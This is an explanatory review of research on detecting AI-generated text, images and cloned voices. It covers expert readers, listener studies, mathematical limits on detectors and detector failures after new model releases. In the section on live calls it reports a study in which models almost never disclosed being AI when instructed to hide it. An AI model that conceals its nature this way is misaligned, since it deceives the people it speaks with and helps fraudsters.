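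The five experts then judged the other four batches. Their majority answer was wrong for only one of 300 articles, a synthetic one they took to be human. The majority flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with so few articles, the panel's actual false positive rate could be as high as 2%. At that rate, if 1% of articles were synthetic, only about a third of the panel's flags would be right.

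Majority voting worked here because the experts noticed different things, whereas it failed for images because people were fooled by the same pictures. One expert noticed that the models often named people Emily or Sarah, which happened in about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another checked whether quotations sounded like natural speech, and a third looked at how the article flowed and whether its details were specific. One expert missed all 30 synthetic articles in the final batch, but the majority still identified every one correctly.

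Russell and colleagues first found one reader in a group of five who was outstanding at recognising generated text, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. This supports the idea that experience matters more than rare talent. But people who write for a living may have been careful readers before they used a model, and nobody randomly assigned them to use one.

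Later studies of other readers have had mixed results. In studies that Ramos reviewed, two raters for a physical therapy programme were 97% and 99% accurate on application statements, while 17 readers for a medical school were 56% accurate. Nobody seems to have repeated the expert experiment on a large scale with models from 2026, so it is unclear whether experts still do as well.

### When the signs change

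Readers can learn to recognise a model's writing because it keeps using the same words and sentence patterns. A widely used model may write millions of texts, so people who use it every day see far more examples than any experimenter could show them. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. The non-experts also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused.

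The value of such a sign depends on how much more often it appears in synthetic text than in human text. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of synthetic articles and 1% of human ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that an article is synthetic by 30. If developers train the next model to use the phrase in only 3% of articles, finding it multiplies the odds by 3. The same happens if the model doesn't change but people start using the phrase in 10% of their articles.

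Both kinds of change have already caused mistakes. OpenAI released o1 during the experiment, and Russell and colleagues used a version called o1-Pro for the last two batches. O1-Pro often used contractions and slang, which one expert took as signs of a human writer. That expert had detected between 87% and 100% of the articles generated by older models, but detected only 17% of those generated by o1-Pro. Another expert, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, flagged 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude batch as generated, after flagging none in the first batch.

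For the final batch, the researchers wrote a guidebook of the signs that the experts looked for, and told o1-Pro to avoid them. The experts' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles. Some signs remained, and the generated articles had at least one new one, using titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more than human writers do. But the experts were less sure, and gave 15% of their answers the lowest confidence rating. The experiment is also a fairly weak test of what developers could do, because a prompt changes a model's style much less than retraining can.

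Changes in human writing mainly cause false accusations. When experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used words such as "delve" or "crucial". These words are becoming more common. Indicator summarises a study of biomedical abstracts from 2024 that found so many extra uses of words such as "delves" that language models had probably processed as many as 10% of the abstracts. Researchers who read such abstracts may well start using the same words, and readers who still treat those words as proof of AI will then falsely accuse more people.

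Expert readers need to keep reading text from new models, just as detectors need to be updated. A reader who stopped in 2024 would know only the signs of generated text that were common then.

### Cloned voices

In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire got an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary election. A magician had made the clone for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people detect clones made with the same company's software. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each, then used each clone to generate the same words its speaker had said in other recordings.

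In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes for all pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. The listeners did not know that any of the voices were synthetic. The 83% figure, which the researchers round to 80%, therefore measures how well a clone passes for a particular person, not how often people miss clones when they are looking for them.

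Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Their d′ was 0.73 and their balanced accuracy was 64%, which is well above chance but too low to help much when answering a phone call.

Most of the clips were short, averaging about five seconds. Listeners did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips, 77% on unscripted ones, and 83% on clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. Many listeners said they had paid attention to breathing or background noise. Background noise made no measurable difference to accuracy, and the worst performers were especially likely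 to mention breathing. The best performers relied more on the pace of speech.

Older experiments mostly found higher accuracy. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found that listeners misjudged about a quarter of clips. Indicator describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,200 people were right 65%, 71% or 81% of the time, depending on which audio collection the clips came from. Better cloning probably explains part of the drop to 64%. But the 16-point gap between collections in the 2024 experiment is larger than the drop, so these numbers can't show how fast accuracy is falling.

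Voice clones do not yet seem to sound more real than human voices, although some synthetic faces look more real than photographs of real faces. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners tended to call clones human, but overall no more often than they did real voices. For a few speakers, though, the clone sounded more real than the original.

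Combining people's answers may work better for voices than for images. When Mai and colleagues averaged many listeners' answers to each clip, AUROC rose from 0.74 for individuals to about 0.95, so the listeners must often have misjudged different clips. Nobody knows whether listeners' mistakes differ as much with current clones as they did with these 2023 clips.

Brief training has done little to help people recognise synthetic speech. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand raised listeners' AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.76. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that short training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not make their answers more accurate. The brain responses mean that some audible difference remained. Longer training might teach people to use that difference, as six blocks of practice did for StyleGAN3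 faces.

### Other languages and live calls

Most voice experiments use English. Ramos includes a 2026 study in which 36 native Korean speakers correctly identified 75% of voices as human or AI. The figure for English is 64%, but the voices came from different generators, so the difference does not show that Korean clones are less convincing. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, an experiment with 1,276 people, makes a fairer comparison. Participants correctly judged 55.3% of audio clips in languages they spoke fluently and 52.3% of clips in other languages. The gap is real but small, which suggests that most of the cues that reveal a clone have little to do with understanding the words.

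Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a caller should ask open-ended questions, because longer and less scripted speech was easier to judge. This is sensible advice against a recorded message or a fraudster who types out each answer. But the unscripted clones in their experiment repeated the words of real people. A model can now generate the answers as well as the voice during a call, and nobody has tested whether open-ended questions help people detect this.

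*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) explains why the old signs that a caller is a machine are disappearing. Early voice assistants passed each request through a chain of separate programs. Newer systems can listen and speak at the same time, so their timing is closer to human conversation. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, say there are clear gaps in knowledge of how people perceive these systems. There seems to be no accuracy figure for live calls comparable with the 64% for recorded clips.

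A caller can also ask, "Are you an AI?" Gausen and colleagues tested this question on a range of text and voice models. Without special instructions, the models often disclosed that they were AI. They did so much less often when playing a role, and almost never in some cases where they were instructed to hide it. Asking is therefore useful when an honest company runs the assistant, but nearly useless when a fraudster does.

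### Comparing text, images, voices and video

*As Good as a Coin Toss* compared images, video and audio, but not text, under similar conditions. Its experiment imitated a social media feed and used synthetic content from publicly available tools. Participants were right on 49.4% of images, 50.7% of silent videos, 53.7% of audio clips and 54.5% of videos with sound. Sound itself seems to help, because accuracy on the same 30 videos was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without it.

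Accuracy was low partly because participants tended to answer "real". They recognised 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which gives a d′ of about 0.1 and a c of 0.33. People who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media did no better than others. This result and the findings on expert readers do not necessarily conflict, because saying that one knows about deepfakes is a much weaker sign of skill than editing a model's writing every day.

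Ramos concludes that people are best at recognising synthetic voices, then images, then text. All three voice studies in the review found accuracy clearly above chance, compared with three of seven results for images and two of 24 for text. The feed experiment also ranked voices above images, but the evidence for putting text last is weaker than it looks.

The review counts a result as clearly above chance only if its confidence interval lies entirely above 50%, and it bases that interval on the number of people, not the number of items each judged. A panel of 20 people would need to be right about 72% of the time to pass, while a panel of 300 would need only 56%. The voice studies had 36, 50 and 294 listeners, but ten of the text studies had 20 readers or fewer. The two raters of application statements were 97% and 99% accurate, but their result did not pass because there were only two of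 them.

The review also gives a weighted accuracy of 58%, but this covers only seven of its 30 studies, all on application statements or academic writing. Two of these, on German academic texts and school essays, supplied 123 of the 178 readers. Ramos did not calculate an average for all 30 studies because they differed too much.

Another problem with averaging over many years is that old results stay in the average. Pooling equal numbers of Epoch AI's early and recent images, for example, would give about 62%, too low for the early images (71%) and too high for the recent ones (54%). Restricting a review to recent papers only partly solves this, because papers take time to appear. One of the 2026 studies in Ramos's review tested ChatGPT-4, which came out in 2023.

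Averaging over people can be just as misleading. The nine readers in Russell and colleagues' first batch had an average balanced accuracy of about 76%, but the non-experts scored about 52% and the experts about 95%. If more people became experts while generated text became harder to recognise, the average could stay the same for years even as both groups got worse.

Measuring the trend properly would require repeating the same task with similar people and fresh samples from each new generator. Jones and Bergen's conversation tests come closest for text, but their format changed from two parties to three after 2024, so even these results do not form a single series.

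## The mathematical limit on any detector

Every score so far comes from particular people judging particular items, and a better judge might have scored higher. But no person or program can score above a limit that depends only on how much synthetic and real content differ.

Schnell describes the problem as two lotteries over all possible texts. One draws each text with the probability that a person would write it, and the other with the probability that a model would generate it. The observer sees one text and has to guess which lottery produced it.

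### From distance to accuracy

Take any group of texts, such as all those that open with a question. The model produces texts in this group with one probability, and people do so with another. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any group can give:

TV = max over groups A of |P_model(A) − P_human(A)| = ½ × Σ |P_model(x) − P_human(x)|

The sum runs over every possible text x. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both. Two invented cases both have a TV of 0.1:

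- **Weak clue:** the model opens 55% of its texts with a question and people open 45% of theirs that way, with no other difference.
- **Rare giveaway:** no person would ever write 10% of the model's texts, the model would never generate 10% of people's texts, and the rest are distributed identically.

The texts that a detector flags are also a group. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the model produces a text in that group, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a person does. The gap between them can't exceed the largest gap for any group, so:

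TPR − FPR ≤ TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and synthetic text is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of synthetic ones. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which gives:

balanced accuracy = ½ + (TPR − FPR)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2

For a TV of 0.1, the maximum is 0.55. A detector reaches it by flagging exactly the texts that the model is more likely than a person to produce. This requires the exact distributions of both model and human text, which no real detector has.

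The limit on AUROC comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* AUROC is the area under the curve that shows a detector's TPR at each FPR. The curve can never rise above FPR + TV, or above 1. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner of the graph with an area of (1 − TV)²/2, so:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, this is 0.595. The best detector doesn't always get that far, as the two invented cases show:

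| Best possible result | Weak clue | Rare giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 1.2% | 11% |

Nobody can calculate TV for real writing because there are too many possible texts, but the inequality means that TV is at least as large as any detector's TPR − FPR. The five expert readers in Russell and colleagues' first batch flagged 93% of synthetic articles and about 3% of human ones, so TV for those articles was at least about 0.9, ignoring sampling error.

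### Many items from one source

A low TV for single items does not rule out detection if the observer has many items from the same source, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. Their example is a social media account with a long history of posts.

The proof uses the group of texts with the largest gap. Suppose a person's posts fall in this group with probability p and a model's posts with probability p + TV. Count how many of the account's n posts fall in the group, and flag the account if the share is above p + TV/2. The chance of a wrong answer is at most e^(−n × TV²/2) for either kind of account. It shrinks toward zero as n grows, as long as TV isn't exactly zero. From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive the number of items that is enough to reach a given AUROC:

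n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − AUROC))

For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.95, this is 100 × ln 40, or about 369 items. For a TV of 0.01 it would be about 37,000, and few accounts post that many.

The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC limit, but in the weak clue case it doesn't. Without that assumption, the same method needs about 600 items to guarantee an AUROC of 0.95. Both this number and the proof's original one are higher than necessary. About 135 items are enough in the weak clue case, and only 11 in the rare giveaway case, because a single giveaway is conclusive. TV alone therefore doesn't determine how many items a detector needs. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) relates the number to the Hellinger divergence, which is much larger in the rare giveaway case.

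The items must also be independent and all come from one source. Posts on the same topic repeat much of the same evidence, so Chakraborty and colleagues add a term to their formula that increases the number of items required when the items are related. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates others doesn't meet the one-source condition.

They also tried the idea on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 when it was given one passage to 0.97 when it was given two. Under the standard statistical model, doubling the evidence would have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else about the setup probably helped.

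None of this is much use to a teacher with a single essay. Running more detectors on the essay doesn't help either once the best one has reached the limit, because they all analyze the same words.

### Why length matters

A longer essay helps a detector because each word adds a little evidence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each token the model's probabilities for what comes next differ slightly from people's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference as the average, over human text, of the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

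Unlike TV, KL adds up exactly. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, given the tokens before it. If the average is 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token text has a total of 5 nats. Two inequalities turn this total into a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2) (Pinsker)

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) (Bretagnolle–Huber)

Pinsker's limit is lower for short texts but gives no information once KL reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. The table uses whichever limit is lower.

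| Length at 0.01 nats per token | Total KL | Highest possible TV | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1 nats | 0.22 | 61% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 75% |
| 100 tokens | 1 nat | 0.71 | 85% |
| 500 tokens | 5 nats | 0.997 | 99.8% |

A tiny difference per token can therefore permit near-perfect detection of a page of text, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a model matches people perfectly on 95% of human texts but gives the other 5% a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. The divergence is again 5 nats, but TV is only 0.05, so no detector can exceed a balanced accuracy of 52.5%.

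The best detector's accuracy depends on how the divergence is spread across the text. If it came in many small, independent amounts, balanced accuracy would be about 94% at 500 tokens and 99% at 1,000. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) describes the long-run pattern for independent tokens. With the false positive rate held fixed, the share of synthetic texts that the best detector misses falls roughly in proportion to e^(−n × KL), where n is the number of tokens and KL is the divergence per token.

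Real tokens aren't independent, but *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a related result without assuming they are. In a long text from a given model, the average surprise per token settles at a value that the model's probabilities determine. Only a tiny fraction of all grammatical texts have this property. A detector with access to the model's probabilities could therefore rule out that model as the source of a long text that lacks it. People may also write texts that have the property, so finding it doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.

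Detectors need more text when synthetic content includes human-like material. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a bound in which the evidence grows with the square of the share that isn't human-like. If half of a synthetic text is human-like, a detector needs about four times more text for the same guarantee than if none of it were.

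### Human writing is not one distribution

The calculations so far treat all human writing as one distribution, but students write differently, and a teacher needs to know whether one particular student wrote an essay. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the inequality to each student separately. If a student's writing is within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of the model's, a detector that catches 80% of synthetic essays must also flag at least 75% of the essays that student wrote.

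Suppose 10% of students write this much like the model. Even if the detector never flagged anyone else, it would flag 7.5% of all honest essays. A university could instead cap the false positive rate at 1% for every student, but the detector would then catch at most 6% of synthetic essays.

Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write so similarly to a model. High false positive rates for a group don't prove that its members write this way, because a badly trained detector would produce them too. The argument does establish that this problem can exist even if models don't improve. The task also matters, because students and models have less room to differ in a 500-word summary of a set article than in an essay on personal experience. Comparing an essay with the student's earlier work changes the problem too, because the earlier work provides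 some information about how that student writes.

### Will models converge on human writing?

Under this limit, detection will fail only if total variation falls close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models can come closer to human text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, describing this convergence as the goal of training and detection as temporary.

There is a real argument behind this. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. Its average error, the cross-entropy, has two parts:

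cross-entropy = entropy of the human text + KL

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce, so training can lower the error only by lowering KL. If training succeeds completely, KL goes to zero, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out, and so does TV, by Pinsker's inequality.

But KL would have to become extremely small. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 for a 500-token text only if the total KL is at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00004 per token. That is 1/250 of the 0.01 in the table, and a longer text would need an even smaller KL per token.

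The argument also describes a model that few people use. After the first stage of training, developers train the model further to be a helpful assistant, which rewards polished, well-organised answers rather than typical human writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to models from before and after assistant training, and kept continuations of about the same length as the human originals. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the texts from the earlier models and 98.5% of those from the assistants. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. The assistants' texts also shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of text from before 2023.

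The 9.2% may reflect how few texts from the earlier models detectors had seen in training, so it doesn't show that those models had nearly converged on human writing. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) supports this explanation. It describes a detector trained on text from eight versions of a model, which was 97.3% accurate on the version without assistant training and 100% on some of the others. Assistant training made detection easier in this test too, but the detector already recognised text from the original model easily because it had seen examples.

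Makers of assistants also have little reason to aim for undetectable text. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that someone who uses a model to improve their English wants good writing, not writing that matches the average person's. A developer can even add a watermark, which increases the distance between generated and human text. Fraudsters and services that "humanise" generated text have the opposite incentive. They may not need much effort, because Anand and colleagues found a way to suppress much of the assistant style without retraining the model. This lowered Pangram's detection rate by more than 90 percentage points for several models. Fraudsters and humanising services could therefore evade existing detectors, though a detector trained on the altered text might still recognise it.

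*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) provides the best evidence that TV is still high. Its detectors separated human and synthetic text almost perfectly, even in single sentences, when the training data matched the test data. If "almost perfectly" means 99% balanced accuracy on 25-token sentences, TV is at least 0.98. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then implies a KL divergence of at least 3.2 nats per sentence, or 0.13 per token. The per-token value is 13 times the figure in the table and thousands of times too high for convergence.

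Human writing could also converge toward generated text. If people pick up its vocabulary, TV will fall even if models stop changing. Human writing could instead drift in other directions, but older examples would still become a poorer guide to it.

Detectors need examples of text that is certainly human. Ren and colleagues point out that text from before 2022 is increasingly outdated, and that newer text might be synthetic. Developers may have to pay writers and find ways to check that they don't use a model. This scarcity could prevent developers from building anything close to the best possible detector, even though it doesn't lower the total variation distance (TV) between human and synthetic text, which limits how well that detector can perform. Detectors may therefore fail even if developers keep updating them and a large difference between human and synthetic text remains.

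A model's ability to imitate human writing does not by itself mean that detection must fail. Current evidence suggests that the distance between ordinary assistant text and human text is large, and that the usual training tends to increase it. The argument that detection must fail is stronger for text from a model trained specifically to reduce that distance, especially if the text is short.

### Images and audio

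The inequalities apply to any two distributions, so they hold for photographs and voices as well as text. The effect of length also applies, and a picture contains far more pixel values than a page contains tokens. If a generator's divergence were only a millionth of a nat per pixel, the total for a 12-megapixel image would be 12 nats, enough to permit almost perfect detection.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reports that billion-parameter models were nearly perfect at modelling photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. But a 12-megapixel photograph has almost 190,000 times as many pixels, and a model that captures the broad layout of light and colour can still get the fine detail wrong.

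Shrinking and compression remove much of that detail. Processing that treats real and synthetic items alike can lower TV but never raise it. If the invented image above shrank to 100,000 pixels with the same divergence per pixel, its total divergence would be 0.1 nats, and no detector could exceed 61% balanced accuracy. Telephone calls have a similar effect on cloned voices, because they carry only part of the sound. The best possible detector could therefore succeed on an original file and fail on the copy that people receive.

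The argument for convergence is weaker for images and audio than for text. Many image and audio generators aren't trained directly on cross-entropy, and their makers mostly want results that look or sound good, so differences from real content that nobody can see or hear may remain. Real photographs may also come to share the statistical traces that detectors now look for in synthetic ones, as phones rely more on neural networks to process pictures.

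## Text detectors and the release of new language models

Text from today's assistants still differs a great deal from human writing, so a well-informed detector should be able to tell them apart. But developers train detectors on text from existing models, and people then use them on text from models released later.

### How developers build a detector

Most commercial text detectors are classifiers, programs that learn to sort items from labelled examples. Ren and colleagues describe the usual method. Developers collect text from before 2022, which they can be fairly sure a person wrote, and ask a language model to rewrite each text. This produces a "synthetic mirror" with the same content, so the classifier can't separate the pair by topic and has to learn differences in style. In *LLMTrace*, a training collection in English and Russian, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) also matched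 the lengths of the human and synthetic texts. Otherwise, a classifier might learn that texts of a certain length are usually synthetic.

The classifier is often a language model adapted to output a score. Pangram's developers trained theirs on millions of texts from dozens of fields and repeatedly added texts close to the border between the two classes.

The last step is to set the threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, developers score human texts that the classifier has never seen and choose the threshold that 1% of them exceed. Because this step uses only human text, the release of a new language model can change how much synthetic text the detector misses but not its false positive rate. Changes in how people write can raise the false positive rate.

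A classifier may also learn something unrelated to who wrote the text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of language. On one public benchmark the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97, but they did much worse on text from other sources and other generators. F1 combines the share of synthetic texts caught with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1. The most influential features also differed between benchmarks. Much of the human text in one benchmark was fiction or came from writers who had been told to disguise their style, while the other drew on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A high score on either benchmark may partly reflect the kind of human text it contains.

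### Detectors that need no training

Some detectors don't need labelled examples. They use an existing language model to calculate how probable each word in a text is, given the words before it. Models tend to choose probable words, so a very predictable text is more likely to be synthetic. In principle, these detectors should work on a new model's text without any update.

In practice, these detectors do poorly. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of three that Tolstykh and colleagues tested, with an F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.99 for their own trained classifier. Another, Binoculars, had an F1 of 0.02 on Russian text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested both detectors on scientific abstracts from 23 versions of language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught a median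 of 4.3% of the synthetic abstracts and Binoculars caught 2.5%. Their median AUROCs were only 0.65 and 0.67, so a looser threshold would not have made them accurate.

One possible reason is that both detectors calculate probabilities with small, fairly old models. Such a model may assign a low probability to a word that a 2026 assistant is very likely to produce.

### Testing trained detectors on 23 model versions

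Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment measured how new releases affect trained detectors. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018 and had each of the 23 model versions rewrite them. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, all released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version first reduced an abstract to a list of key points, then wrote a new abstract from the list.

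The researchers built each detector by training RoBERTa, a small language model, on 3,164 human abstracts and the same number of rewrites. They tested it on 791 other papers, using a threshold that flagged 1% of human abstracts in a separate set. All the text came from one journal, which should have made detection easier. They then compared four ways of maintaining a detector, which differed only in which models' rewrites it was trained on.

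| Versions used in training | Synthetic abstracts caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | Median of 99.9% |
| The version under test and the vendor's earlier ones | Median of 99.3% |
| Only the vendor's earlier versions | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only the vendor's earliest version, with no updates | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions; 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

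On the day a new model comes out, detectors have normally been trained only on earlier versions. This was usually good enough, with a median detection rate of 95.4% for the 18 versions that caused no collapse. Detectors trained on earlier Llama versions still caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites, even though Meta had changed the architecture. But the detection rate fell to 3.8% for Meta's next model in the experiment, Muse-Glimmer, a small model from August 2026 that anyone can download.

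A static detector therefore loses accuracy at an uneven rate. One trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September 2024 would still have caught most Qwen3.8 text almost two years later, but one trained on all of OpenAI's models up to April 2025 would have failed that August, when GPT-5 came out.

The two collapses persisted when the experiment was changed. When the allowed false positive rate was raised to 5%, detectors trained on earlier model versions still caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. A much simpler detector, which only compared how often words occurred in human and synthetic abstracts, caught 4.4% and 1.8%. Detection also dropped sharply at the same two models with two other rewriting prompts.

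Detectors trained on new models also failed to recognise text from old ones. Those trained on any of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions, from June 2026, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If a developer replaced old training examples with new ones, the detector would stop recognising text from old models, and plenty of that text is still around.

The older detectors failed because they had learned differences between human and machine text that did not hold for the new models, not because the new models wrote like people. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% of them, so the total variation distance between those rewrites and human abstracts was at least about 0.96.

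### Vocabulary as a warning sign

Language models differ in their writing habits. Two people compared 40 abstracts with rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 added em dashes to 13 abstracts, while Maverick added none. Maverick reduced the use of "we" in 28 abstracts, compared with seven for GPT-5. A detector that relies on one model's habits may find few of them in another model's text.

Nakajima and Mizuno measured such differences by comparing how often two versions used each word. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is:

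JSD = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with base-2 logarithms. JSD is 0 if each word is equally frequent in both versions and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

For each of the 253 pairs of versions, the researchers compared the difference in vocabulary (JSD) with how well a detector trained on one version caught the other. The rank correlation was −0.85, so detection was usually worse when the vocabularies differed more. The correlation was still −0.80 after adjusting for the time between releases, differences in length and whether the versions came from the same vendor. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which detection collapsed, also differed most in vocabulary from any earlier version by the same vendor.

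This could give detector developers an early warning. They could collect a few thousand texts on the day a model came out and calculate the model's JSD from older models before its text reached their customers. But the correlation comes from past releases, and the researchers leave open how well it would hold for future ones. The change in vocabulary may also be only one visible part of a wider change in style.

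*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) found evidence of a wider change in essays on two questions from the GRE, a graduate admission test. Its detectors measured how predictable each essay was to GPT-2, rather than which words a model favoured. Detectors trained on any one of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini worked well on the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8, but poorly on o4-mini and GPT-5, which resembled each other. Like o4-mini, o1 and o3-mini work through a problem before answering, so that ability alone can't explain the drop in performance. A detector trained on essays from all the models recognised each of them well.

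### Covering every model at once

Training on every model worked with seven closely related models, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it has a drawback when the models are more varied. They tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. One ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. The other used a single pooled detector trained on a mixture of all the versions' rewrites. The table also includes the 23 detectors with one joint threshold, set so that the whole group would flag about 1% of human abstracts.

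| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median share of rewrites missed | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | Under 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, one joint threshold | 1.1% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 2.8% | 33.8% |

The 23 separate detectors missed almost no AI-rewritten abstracts but flagged about one in eight human ones. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 21%, so several detectors must have flagged some of the same human abstracts. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 abstracts and a typical model has rewritten 1,000 of them. The separate detectors would catch nearly all 1,000 but also flag about 1,070 human abstracts, so fewer than half of their flags would be right. About 93% of the pooled detector's flags would be right.

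The pooled detector was weak at detecting Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. It had been trained on only about 140 of them, because each training paper supplied one rewrite from a randomly chosen version. But even when the researchers trained it on every available rewrite, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's, compared with 2.6% for a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone.

Muse-Glimmer may be hard to detect because it changes the original abstracts less. Its rewrites kept 90% of the numbers on average, more than any other version's. They also tied with Qwen2.5's as the closest to the originals in overall meaning, and Qwen2.5 was the version the pooled detector missed second most often. Two models are too few to establish this explanation, but it would fit the earlier finding that edited text is harder to tell from human text than fully generated text.

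Adding other vendors' models to the pooled detector's training data did not help it detect GPT-5's rewrites. Trained on all 11 versions that came before GPT-5, it caught 26.7% of the rewrites, almost exactly the same share as a detector trained only on OpenAI's versions.

### A commercial detector before and after an update

Companies that sell detectors have far more data than these researchers, and they update their products. Ren and colleagues were testing Pangram when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Pangram had been nearly perfect on abstracts by older models, but it labelled only 34% of those by GPT-5.4 as fully or partly AI-written. It did much better after an update in May.

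The 34% may not apply to other kinds of text. In Pangram's own test at about the same time, its detector caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's output. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that text length, the prompt or the subject matter could be responsible. Someone using Pangram on scientific abstracts that spring could have missed most of GPT-5.4's text for about two months, even though Pangram's published figure was accurate for its own test.

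Nakajima and Mizuno tested the updated version, Pangram 3.3.2, in September. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The true rate is very unlikely to be above 0.11%. The share of synthetic abstracts it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

The timing of Pangram's update seems to explain the two extremes. GPT-5 had been out for nine months when Pangram released the update, and Muse-Glimmer came out about three months after the update. But across all 23 versions, release date was not significantly related to the share Pangram missed. Eighteen of those versions were older than the update. The average miss rate, calculated from the rates for each field, was about 32%.

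A strict threshold probably accounts for part of this, because Pangram's false positive rate was about 0.02%, while the researchers allowed their own detectors 1%. Pangram also missed more synthetic abstracts in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

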